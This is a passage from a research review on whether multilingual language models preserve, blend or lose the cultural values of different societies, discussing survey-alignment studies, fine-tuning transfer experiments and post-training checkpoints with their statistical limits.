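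The models' answers varied by language. On World Values Survey questions, they differed significantly for 42% to 51% of country pairs, depending on the model. But these differences had little relation to the differences between real populations. Across 11 topics and three models, the correlations with the survey ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. On ethical values, the correlations for all three models were within 0.04 of zero.

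With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The disagreement between the models is harder to dismiss. Their scores for religious values had pairwise correlations of 0.09, −0.31 and 0.05, even though two of the three models were trained on Wikipedia. If all three had captured real differences between societies, their scores should have agreed much better. The method may also have added variation, because the probability of a word like "important" depends partly on how common the word is in each language. Answers that change with the language are therefore weak evidence of culture until someone compares them with people's answers.

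### Language scores and survey answers

Later models write far better, so researchers can test whether alignment with local values improves with language skill. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, did this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three successive OpenAI models, ending with GPT-4o. In each language, they asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. The alignment score was the rank correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined people in favour and the share of real survey respondents in favour.

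They fitted a regression of the form

alignment = *a* + 0.62 × consistency + *b* × language ability,

where *a* varies by model and *b* varies by language and by family of models. Language ability is the model's average score on standard tests in that language. Consistency is the correlation between a model's answers when it faces the same topics repeatedly.

For the Gemma models, *b*, the slope relating language ability to value match, was positive and significant in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was 0.11 in English, 0.09 in Portuguese, 0.01 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, and only the English and Dutch figures were significant. OpenAI's models matched Dutch speakers' values less well as their Dutch improved. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold below which models gain from understanding the language and the instructions better. Stronger models would already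 understand both, so their match would depend on other things. With three models per family, each slope is fitted to very few points, and the more fluent models also differed in size or training.

The largest effect came from consistency. When the researchers resampled the human data, they found consistencies of 0.66 to 0.84, and every model scored lower. Inconsistency limits a model's alignment score even if its underlying answers match the population's perfectly. By a standard statistical formula, such a model with a consistency of 0.3 could expect a score of at most about √0.3, or 0.55. The best scores in the study were around 0.4. Some of the apparent misalignment may therefore be inconsistency, and a model can appear to move closer to Danish values just because its answers become more consistent.

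Danish and Dutch are each mainly the language of one country, which made them a clear test of whether a language's text determines a model's values. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to Dutch speakers in their values, and three of the six leaned towards American values in Danish. None did in Portuguese, so the lean towards American values doesn't appear in every language other than English.

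Tests of factual knowledge show a similar gap. *MSQA* (2026), which tested 21 models on questions from 11 language groups, found that strong multilingual performance can mask weak knowledge of local culture. *CultureScope* (2025) concluded from tests on Spanish and Chinese cultures that cultural ability depends on cultural knowledge, not just knowledge of the language.

### Distances between countries

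An alignment score measures how well a model matches each country separately, so it doesn't show whether the model has pushed countries closer together, as averaging would. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) measured the distances between countries directly in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each asks how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

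The researchers asked the model the questions in the languages that the surveys had used in each country, without naming the country, and repeated each question ten times. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. They measured the distance between two countries as the square root of the average squared difference between their answers, once using the survey answers and once using the model's.

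The distances shrank mostly between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. Within each group they tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language. The model therefore did not blend everyone equally, since that would have shrunk all the distances.

The design alone produces some of this pattern. Kenyans answered 86% of their questionnaires in English, so 86% of the model's score for Kenya comes from its English answers, which also represent Britain. Argentina, Chile and Mexico are all represented by the model's Spanish answers, so their scores can't differ. The results show what happens when language is the only cue, and a model might separate Kenya from Britain much better if the prompt named the country.

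The pattern also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Questions | Model compared with people | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Stricter almost everywhere | Nearly disappeared |
| Personal and bioethical matters | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close in WEIRD countries, probably more accepting elsewhere | Shrank |
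| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting outside WEIRD countries | No clear pattern |
| Political violence | One question | More accepting | Grew |

The word "probably" is there because Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves. They describe the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries on personal and bioethical matters. But they define a deviation as the survey's answer minus the model's, and they report mostly negative deviations for these countries, which would make the model more accepting. Their discussion also suggests a more accepting model, since its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, where people accept these behaviours more. On public order, they report a consistent shift outside WEIRD countries in their results but no strong distortion along cultural lines in their discussion, so that row deserves little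 weight.

Most of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups comes from personal and bioethical questions. These results fit the worry about dilution best, but they can't show whether the values blended or the majority's values replaced the others. The model's strictness about civic rules needs another explanation, since it condemned bribery and tax cheating more than people in WEIRD countries do as well. On political violence, the answers moved in the opposite direction from averaging, but this result rests on one question whose meaning may shift in translation.

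### Whether the prompt's language steers answers

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether asking a question in a different language brings out the values of that language's speakers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that it usually does. They gave eight models 144 World Values Survey questions and asked for a percentage for each answer option, such as 31% for the first and 4% for the second. The score is 1 minus the scaled distance between these percentages and a country's actual survey percentages, so a perfect match scores 1.

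The study covered eight languages in ten countries, all places where the survey had used a single language. Switching from English to the local language improved the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The table gives the results for China and Germany, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from that country.

| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
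|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, with country | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, with country | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, using the local language closed roughly an eighth of the distance to a perfect score, about as much as naming the country did. For GPT-5, the newest model in the test, naming the country helped much more, and the local language then added almost nothing.

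Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with the average of all the surveyed countries' answers. That average matched most countries better than the model's default answers in English, which fitted the United States and some other developed countries best.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt's language made little difference to the values models expressed. They collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo and asked four models, in English and Chinese, to argue both sides and then agree or disagree. They scored the answers on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-R1's scores each differed significantly between the languages on two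 dimensions, but most other differences were not significant.

The choice of models explains little of this disagreement, because both teams tested the same versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In the first study, DeepSeek-R1's match with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850 with Chinese prompts. In the second, the same model's answers showed less acceptance of unequal power in Chinese than in English, although Hofstede's figures show high acceptance in China.

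The questions probably matter more. Survey questions deal with religion, family and politics in general terms, and models may have memorised some of the published results. The debate statements include a call to abolish the Electoral College, which elects American presidents, and one about Britain's exit from the European Union. There is little reason for a model to respond to such statements differently for a Chinese user.

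The two studies also measured different things. One compared percentages, so a change from 70% to 60% in favour would count. Negru and colleagues kept only the most frequent of five answers, so a model that went from agreeing nine times in ten to six times in ten would usually show no change. They also measured some dimensions with few statements, only 24 for long-term orientation. GPT-4.1's indulgence score differed by 0.32 between languages on a scale from −2 to 2, but with only 48 statements this was not significant. There could be moderate effects that their test was too small to detect.

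### Naming the country

Tests of newer models help settle what language alone can do. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared four kinds of prompt, all in the local language. The first gave only the survey question. The other three also stated that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The figures below show how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of people in the country, compared with asking the same model in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means the answers moved further away.

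| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Their answers changed by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. This fits the finding that German did not improve GPT-5's answers. It also shows how much the measure matters, since these models answered World Values Survey questions too, but had to choose one option instead of stating percentages.

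Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, whose three country prompts gave almost the same result. GPT-5.4's distance from people's answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable. If 60% of a country answers yes and 40% no, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from the country's distribution.

Models predict national opinion better than their own answers reflect it, which is further evidence that they know more about it than they ordinarily express. When a user mentions being from Jordan and asks a question about values, the reply reflects little of what the model knows about Jordanian opinion. Whether it should is a separate question, since someone who asks for a model's view may not want the average opinion of their compatriots. Steerable pluralism, by contrast, concerns prompts that ask for a named group's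 perspective.

Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose people differ from the models' English defaults in several obvious ways. They improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's got worse for all three. Religion was the easiest subject to predict. Trust in institutions was much harder, and GPT-5.4 overstated it in India and failed to predict its unusually high level in China. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts between societies better than the finer ones. Gemini's results leave out many questions because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

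### Models built for one society

If pooling the world's text dilutes a society's values, a model built mainly for that society should match those values better. Several countries have such models, which provide a rough natural experiment. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones.

The researchers first placed the models on a map that uses ten World Values Survey questions to position countries along two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. With ordinary prompts, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six Indian models was. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest of the six, but Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from, was closer.

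The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models matched American answers significantly better than Indian ones, and the other three favoured neither country. Asking in Hindi produced a significant tilt towards India in two models, but the tilts were only 7% and 4% of the largest possible.

One of these questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Among Indians, 53% considered it somewhat or very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans considered it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. This is the most common American answer, but it leaves out nearly all the disagreement among Americans, so it represents neither population well.

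Training models for India didn't reliably add knowledge of Indian customs. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the global models they were built from. On questions about Indian customs, three did worse than their parent models, and the fourth scored only 53% to its parent's 50%. Sarvam-M scored 35% on Indian etiquette when the prompt named only the country, while its parent, Mistral, scored 61%.

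*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found no general advantage for local models either. When asked to predict answers from its home country, the Arabic model Jais moved further from people's real answers, while all four large models moved closer. A small Russian model from Yandex and the Hindi model Airavata improved, but less than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. However, the local models were far smaller, and the scores measure improvement over each model's own English answers. A local model that already reflected its society in English would have little room to improve, so the scores can't show which model matched the society best.

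The evidence on Chinese models is mixed. Negru and colleagues conclude that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries where they were made. But their main comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. When they counted all the relevant statements, Qwen matched Hofstede's description of China, while DeepSeek-R1 resembled the American models in rejecting unequal power. Liu and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 didn't match China especially well and had much the same pattern across countries as GPT-4.

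These results are evidence against the idea that training in a local language is enough to give a model local values. They are weaker evidence on whether a separate model could preserve a society's values, because few of these models were trained mainly on that society's own writing. Most of the Indian ones started from a global model. The developers of three of them then machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages and trained on those, which is close to the case in which A's answers are written in B's language. Krutrim-2 is the most informative exception, because an Indian company appears to have trained it from scratch and it still leaned towards American opinion. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is a shortage of text written by Indians.

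### From survey answers to behaviour

These survey scores all measure stated opinions. A model might reproduce a country's answers about obedience to parents and still give its people advice that is foreign to their culture when they quarrel with their father. Surveys of people have a similar limit. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in a standard values questionnaire. Participants also chose realistic situations that they considered important in their culture and ranked the values that should guide a response.

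The researchers then checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model sorted the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would weaken the measured link. But priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction on law and social justice but well below it on personal life choices, so a single profile of a person or a country can't capture both rankings.

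The same answer can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean participant stressed accuracy while the Chinese participant stressed social order. A model that matched their answer could still give either of them a justification they would reject, or advice they would disagree with on a related question where accuracy and social order conflict.

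Yao and colleagues also asked models to simulate members of the four societies. This brought the models' answers closer to people's, including for regional models, but random samples of real participants were still a much better guide. In nearly all the societies, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults.

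Watching people use a model gives more direct evidence about behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces, including ones about a favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided essays (0.575 on a measure of textual similarity) than those written with GPT-4o (0.559). For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

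Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian. The descriptions still read as though written for tourists, with phrases like "spices that tell a story". The essays' similarity to unaided Indian writing hardly changed, at 0.578.

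## What training on one culture does to the values of another

Researchers can test where a model's values come from by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small amount of text) and checking which answers change. If training in one language changes the values a model expresses in another, fine-tuning on Korean text should move its German answers towards Korean values.

### Answers that flip whatever the language

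Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) were the first to test this, in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They asked mT5, a family of multilingual models from Google, 237 World Values Survey questions in the same 13 languages and counted how many answers changed after fine-tuning. They used the fill-the-gap versions of the questions that Arora and colleagues had introduced, with choices such as "important" or "unimportant".

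The fine-tuning text was in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. Each language had translations of the same sentences, so the researchers could change the language without changing the content. They also tried English news from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News to see whether political slant mattered.

Training on only 2,000 sentences of Wikipedia or news text changed 7% to 35% of answers, and training on as many sentences of religious text changed 9% to 43%. Among the news sources, Reuters, which the researchers had picked for its neutrality, tended to change the most answers.

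Most of these changes had little to do with the language of the training text. On average, only 14% occurred with just one fine-tuning language. A German answer that flipped after training on Korean had usually also flipped after training on Farsi, Hindi or Russian. The overall direction of change also depended mostly on the language of the questions. There were exceptions, such as the Farsi Bible, which pushed answers in several languages in a different direction from the other translations.

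This looks more like instability than one culture overwriting another. If training on Korean text had given the model Korean values, it should have flipped different answers than training on Farsi text did. If a model gives "important" a probability of 51%, almost any further training will move that figure slightly, and a fall of two points is enough to change the recorded answer. Choenni and colleagues also suspect that the model is more confident of its answers in some languages than in others.

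The comparison with real people supports this. After training on the Bible, the model's Tagalog answers moved closer to survey results from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, the four countries the researchers checked. Its Vietnamese answers moved closer to Germany's results (the correlation rose by 0.15) and further from Vietnam's (it fell by 0.14). Neither change looks like a shift towards Korean or Russian values.

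However, a Korean translation of the Bible doesn't contain the opinions of Korean writers. The experiment tested whether a language conveys its speakers' values when the content stays the same, and found that it mostly did not. Text that Koreans wrote about their own lives might have a different effect.

Choenni and colleagues also estimated which training sentences most influenced each changed answer. If a verse changed an answer because of its meaning, the same verse should be influential in both Korean and Russian. But when two fine-tuning languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. Within a single fine-tuning language, the same sentences often influenced answers in many test languages, with an overlap of up to 20% for Farsi and Hindi, 49% for Korean and 62% for Russian. The researchers conclude that the text's meaning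 may not be the main reason for the changes.

The last experiment, which bears most directly on averaging, compared a model fine-tuned on 2,500 sentences in each of the four languages with models fine-tuned on 10,000 sentences in a single language. Training on the mixture changed 31% of answers on average, about as many as training on one language (28%). But training on one language made a model's answers in all 13 test languages very similar, while the mixture kept them more distinct. The mixture also gave the best match to which real countries resemble each other, though the answers in each language still matched the survey poorly.

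### Whether a culture's own examples work best

If a model learns a culture's values from that culture's examples, training on them should help it reflect those values more than training on another culture's examples does. Three later studies tested versions of this prediction and found inconsistent support at best.

*From Surveys to Narratives* used World Values Survey data to train a separate adapter for each of ten cultures. It then tested every adapter on every culture, mostly by asking whether a text was offensive. For each culture, it divided the score of that culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter got, then averaged these ratios over the ten cultures. A result of 1 would mean that every culture's own adapter scored best on that culture. Llama-3.1-8B got 0.76, so a culture's own adapter scored about a quarter lower than the best one on average.

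The paper calls this cultural interference, but each adapter was trained on only one culture, so other cultures' examples could not have caused it. More likely, the adapters learned little about their own cultures from the survey data. They did learn to follow instructions better, since the share of unusable responses fell from 21% to 11%, but the average score on the cultural tests fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

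Survey training also affected performance on a general exam covering subjects such as biology and chemistry. Before instruction tuning, Llama scored 35.1 on this exam. The Turkish adapter lowered the score to 19.7, and the Bengali one raised it to 48.7. Opinions about family and religion have no obvious bearing on chemistry, so this looks like the same instability that Choenni and colleagues found.

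Adding short scenarios that illustrate everyday norms raised Llama's distinctiveness score from 0.76 to 0.89, but Gemma's only from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen's from 0.92 to 0.94. Adding Wikipedia articles about each culture as well lowered the scores to 0.76 for Llama, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, no better than with survey data alone. The measure is also flawed, because if all ten adapters were identical, every culture's own adapter would tie for best and the score would be exactly 1. Qwen's high scores may therefore mean that its adapters hardly differed.

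Examples closer to the test seem to work better than survey answers, which may be part of why CultureManager's task-specific adapters did well. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) used only 12 examples. Their test has about 3,200 statements about customs in 13 Arab countries, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. They took the examples from one country, one for each topic, such as food or weddings, and measured the effect on all 13 countries. They tried both putting the examples in the prompt and training the model to prefer the example answers to its own.

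The 12 examples often helped other countries a great deal. With training, they raised average accuracy by 18 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 23 for Gemma 2. The two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM and SILMA, already scored about 70% and gained about one point or less. Almheiri and colleagues see this as a sign that models develop a broader understanding of Arab culture. But they also tried examples from the United States and from two parts of Indonesia, Aceh and Papua:

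| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen2.5, in prompt | Qwen2.5, trained | ALLaM, in prompt | ALLaM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Arab countries, average | 69.3% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 73.3% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |

American examples improved Qwen's answers about Arab customs as much as Arab examples did. They can't have taught it about those customs, so they must have taught it something more general, probably how to handle this kind of question. Gemma's results suggest the same. Gemma started at 34.6%, barely better than guessing among three options, so examples had plenty of room to improve how it answered. Its gain from training ranged from 6 points with Yemeni examples to 34 with Jordanian ones, and it is hard to explain that spread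 by how much Yemenis and Jordanians have in common with other Arabs.

Almheiri and colleagues also examined Qwen's activations after training it on examples from the United Arab Emirates. Simple classifiers became better at recognising Emirati material from these activations, but not material from other countries. The model's accuracy still rose for all of those countries. It therefore seems to have improved on them without representing them more distinctly.

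Cultural closeness mattered a little more on a second test, which scored the probability the model assigned to the correct ending instead of asking it to choose one. Adding Arab examples to the prompt raised ALLaM's score from 36.4% to 39.9% on average, slightly more than adding American or Indonesian examples did.

The third study, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026, *MET*), tested moral reasoning. They gave models dilemmas with a description of a character and asked whether that character would find an action acceptable. The answer could be yes, no or ambiguous. They trained Qwen3-4B on one of six languages at a time (English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi or Malay) and tested it on all six.

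Training on a similar language helped more than training on a similar culture. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, and training on either one raised the other's F1 score by 2.1 points. Chinese and Korean share a Confucian heritage, but training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Grammar and script also mattered in the transfer scores for language skill. The differences are small, though, and come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

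Training on the target language alone raised the Korean score by 9.8 points but lowered the English and Chinese scores, which improved more with training on other languages. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on one language can reinforce its cultural biases, while exposure to several reduces them. Their main system, trained on all six languages in equal amounts, raised English by 2.8 points and Chinese by 3.1 compared with the same prompts and no training. These two languages therefore scored higher with the mixture than with their own examples alone. Korean gained 7.5 points from the mixture, apparently less than from Korean examples alone.

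Bias is only one possible explanation. Another is that the model trained on the mixture got about six times as much training, if each single-language model saw only its own share of the examples. The test also doesn't measure which values a culture holds. The correct answer depends on the values in the character's description, so a model could improve just by reading that description more carefully. A language model wrote the training dilemmas in every language, so they are a weak substitute for six societies' own moral arguments.

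### When transfer helps and when it misleads

Each question in these tests has one right answer, so the tests can't show what happens when cultures disagree. The share of B's people who accept divorce is a fact that stays the same whoever asks, and a model that learned it from English text should be able to state it in B's language. But cultures don't share an answer to whether divorce *is* acceptable. If training carries A's usual answer into B's language, the model becomes more consistent but loses B's usual answer.

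Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured both effects at once in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*. They took the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and applied four methods that make a model treat languages more alike. They tested universal knowledge with exam questions translated into six languages. They tested local knowledge with questions about everyday life, removing the country's name so that only the language indicated which answer fitted. For example, a model asked in Greek for the emergency number should give the Greek number, not 911.

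All four methods raised exam scores and lowered scores on local questions. Making the model's activations for a sentence and its translation more similar raised exam scores the most, by 2.3 percentage points. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised exam scores by 1.9 points but lowered local scores by 3.4, the largest drop. Fine-tuning on translated instructions lowered local scores the least and raised exam scores by 0.9 points. After each of the three kinds of training, the model chose American or British answers more often when asked in other languages.

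The model trained on translated instructions still had some of the local knowledge. A steering vector like the one Veselovsky and colleagues used raised its local score from 46.9% to 48.1%. Steering worked better in later layers, where it no longer reduced exam scores. It helped less in models with stronger alignment, and Han and colleagues conclude that those models had permanently lost some cultural nuance. The evidence doesn't establish that the loss is permanent, because another method might bring out answers that steering could not.

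The local questions were about customs and institutions, but opinions can spread between languages too. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two models towards left-wing or right-wing views. Their opinions shifted in all five languages tested, and on most issues the shifts did not differ significantly between languages. If the same happens with views on which societies differ, a developer who trains a model on one society's opinions may also change what it tells people in other societies.

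Political terms are a further problem because the same word can stand for different positions. "Liberal" usually means left of centre in the United States but often means pro-market in Europe. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) therefore recommends sharing general language skill across societies but calibrating political categories for each one. A model could still learn both senses of "liberal" from shared text if the context shows which one applies.

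### Why agreement is a poor test of values

One recent method deliberately trains a model to agree with itself across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) start from the observation that models sometimes know more about a culture in its own language than in English. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about a culture several times in English and several times in the local language.
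2. A program measures how similar the answers are within each language. The language with the more consistent answers counts as the stronger one.
3. The program picks the most typical answer in the stronger language and translates it into the weaker one.
4. The model trains on that translation, together with its own critique of an answer it gave in the weaker language.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on everyday customs in 16 countries and regions. The average score in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9, and scores improved for every region. When they chose the training answers at random instead of by consistency, the average reached only 55.9, so consistency was a useful guide to which answers were right.

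In local languages, the average score rose only from 45.7 to 45.9. That rise came from Britain and the United States, where the local language is English. Across the other 14 regions, the average fell from 40.7 to 40.5, and nine of them scored lower than before. Spain gained 9 points, while the already low scores for Sundanese, Hausa, Assamese and Amharic fell by 2.6 to 3.5 points. Soegeng and colleagues attribute these drops to a shortage of training examples, since Sundanese, Hausa and Assamese together made up less than 1% of the cultural data. Knowledge transferred much more reliably into English than into the smaller languages.

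Consistency is a reasonable guide to facts, because a model that names a different Korean holiday dish each time probably hasn't learned the right one. But inconsistent answers about values may simply reflect a divided society. In the two-culture example, 20% of A's writers answer yes. If a model reproduces this split, two of its answers in A's language will agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). If 60% of B's writers answer yes, instead of 80%, two answers in B's language will agree only 52% of the time. The method would then treat A's language as stronger and train the model to answer "no" in B's language, although most of B's writers say yes.

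The more united society's answer would prevail, regardless of which culture had more text or better arguments. Even if B's language came out stronger, the method would keep only B's most typical answer and discard the minority's view. Soegeng and colleagues built the method for cultural knowledge, where this matters less, but a developer who used it on moral questions could average values as people fear, or come closer to replacing minority views with the majority's.

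### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies varies the amount of one culture's own writing in a model's pretraining data and then measures the model's values. Fine-tuning is a poor substitute, because most cultural material is in the pretraining data. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of the pretraining documents they sampled, compared with 12% of the prompts in a large instruction-tuning collection.

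The closest experiment so far is *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), by the team behind *MAPLE*. The researchers pretrained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters, on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages to test whether the second language changes how a model represents *English* concepts. For example, a model also trained on Chinese might represent "wedding dress" as closer to "red" than to "white".

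Two separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the researchers first used 3,000 common English words to align them. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts, including individualism versus collectivism and sacred versus secular. To allow for chance, they also measured how much English-only models differed when only the random seed changed.

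In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved English concepts more than changing the random seed did on average. This was true whether the two models had read the same amount of English or trained for the same number of steps. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. The effect therefore isn't just the kind of instability that complicates the fine-tuning results, although some individual estimates were uncertain and each bilingual model had only one seed.

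These shifts took place inside the models, and nobody tested whether they changed any answers. They also may not be cultural, since words in two languages rarely have exactly the same meanings, and that could move a concept without any difference in values. *MAPLE* avoided this problem by using only English news, but it measured how well models predicted news when a continent's text was left out, rather than what values they held.

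A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would pretrain matched models with and without B's own writing, using several random seeds for each. One comparison would keep the amount of A's text fixed and another would keep the total fixed, because a change could otherwise come from longer training or from less of A's text. Researchers would then compare the models' answers, with and without a cue, with surveys of both populations. Adding B's text should change even a perfect model's answer to a question without a cue, from 20% yes to 26% in the two-culture example. Only a change in the answers given with a cue for A would therefore show that training on B had altered the model's answers about A.

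## At which stage of training cultural differences shrink

Nobody has run that experiment, but some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and comparing them gives a rougher test. If pooling the world's text averages cultures, the averaging should already appear in the base model. If the base model reproduces cultural differences that the finished assistant loses, post-training is the likelier cause.

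### One model from pretraining to assistant

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with three checkpoints of Tulu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from it. Ziaei asked each model to answer as a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The prompt described the person in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and how traditional their values were. The model answered one of six questions, such as how justifiable homosexuality is, with a number. Ziaei repeated this for 10,000 pairings of a question with a respondent, drawn from 12 countries.

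Ziaei measured spread for each country and question by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of real people's answers. A spread of 1 means that a model's simulated Nigerians differ from one another as much as real Nigerians do, and 0 means that they all give the same answer.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
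| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned version trained further on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning halved the overall spread, from 1.22 to 0.59, and raised accuracy by less than a point. It also opened a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest, which the later stages didn't close. Other post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, had gaps of 0.20 or more. Qwen 3.5 9B was the exception, with a gap of at most 0.08, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

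The last row shows a model that Ziaei trained on 100,000 answers to 15 other survey questions. Its spread for Nigeria was only 0.11, yet its accuracy there was 60.9%, higher than its 53.1% for the United States. It reached that accuracy by predicting the same answers for nearly all Nigerians. Ordinary post-training reduced the spread less than this survey training did.

One question was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. Of those respondents, 79% had given that answer, but Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always. GPT-4o also answered "never" every time. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and drew answers from those probabilities, the spread on this question rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o could therefore represent disagreement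 that its single answers didn't show. But the method gave twice the human spread on the importance of family, which hardly anyone disputes.

In the main tests, every model gave its most likely answer. To check whether this explained the narrow spread, Ziaei sampled answers from the survey-trained Tulu model's probabilities instead. Only 3.7% of the answers changed and the spread barely changed, so the probabilities themselves had become too narrow. But Ziaei ran this check only on survey-trained models, so always choosing the most likely answer could still explain some of the earlier drop at instruction tuning.

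These figures measure disagreement within countries, not differences between them. A model could give every Nigerian one answer and every Australian another, which would preserve the difference between the two countries but erase the disagreement within each. On the wife-beating question, both kinds of difference disappeared.

### Whether the base model's spread is real disagreement

A wide spread of answers is a form of pluralism only if it reflects what people think. Answering at random on a ten-point scale would produce a standard deviation of 2.87. On the wife-beating question, the standard deviation of people's real answers was 2.95 in Kenya and 1.99 in Nigeria, so the random spread would be 0.97 times Kenya's and 1.44 times Nigeria's. A model that knew nothing about either country and answered at random would therefore look about as diverse as Kenyans and more diverse than Nigerians.

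The base model was right half the time, whereas guessing would have been right about a fifth of the time. But giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of who was asked, would have been right 52.6% of the time. The base model also missed by an average of 1.12 points on the answer scales, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the Tulu checkpoints.

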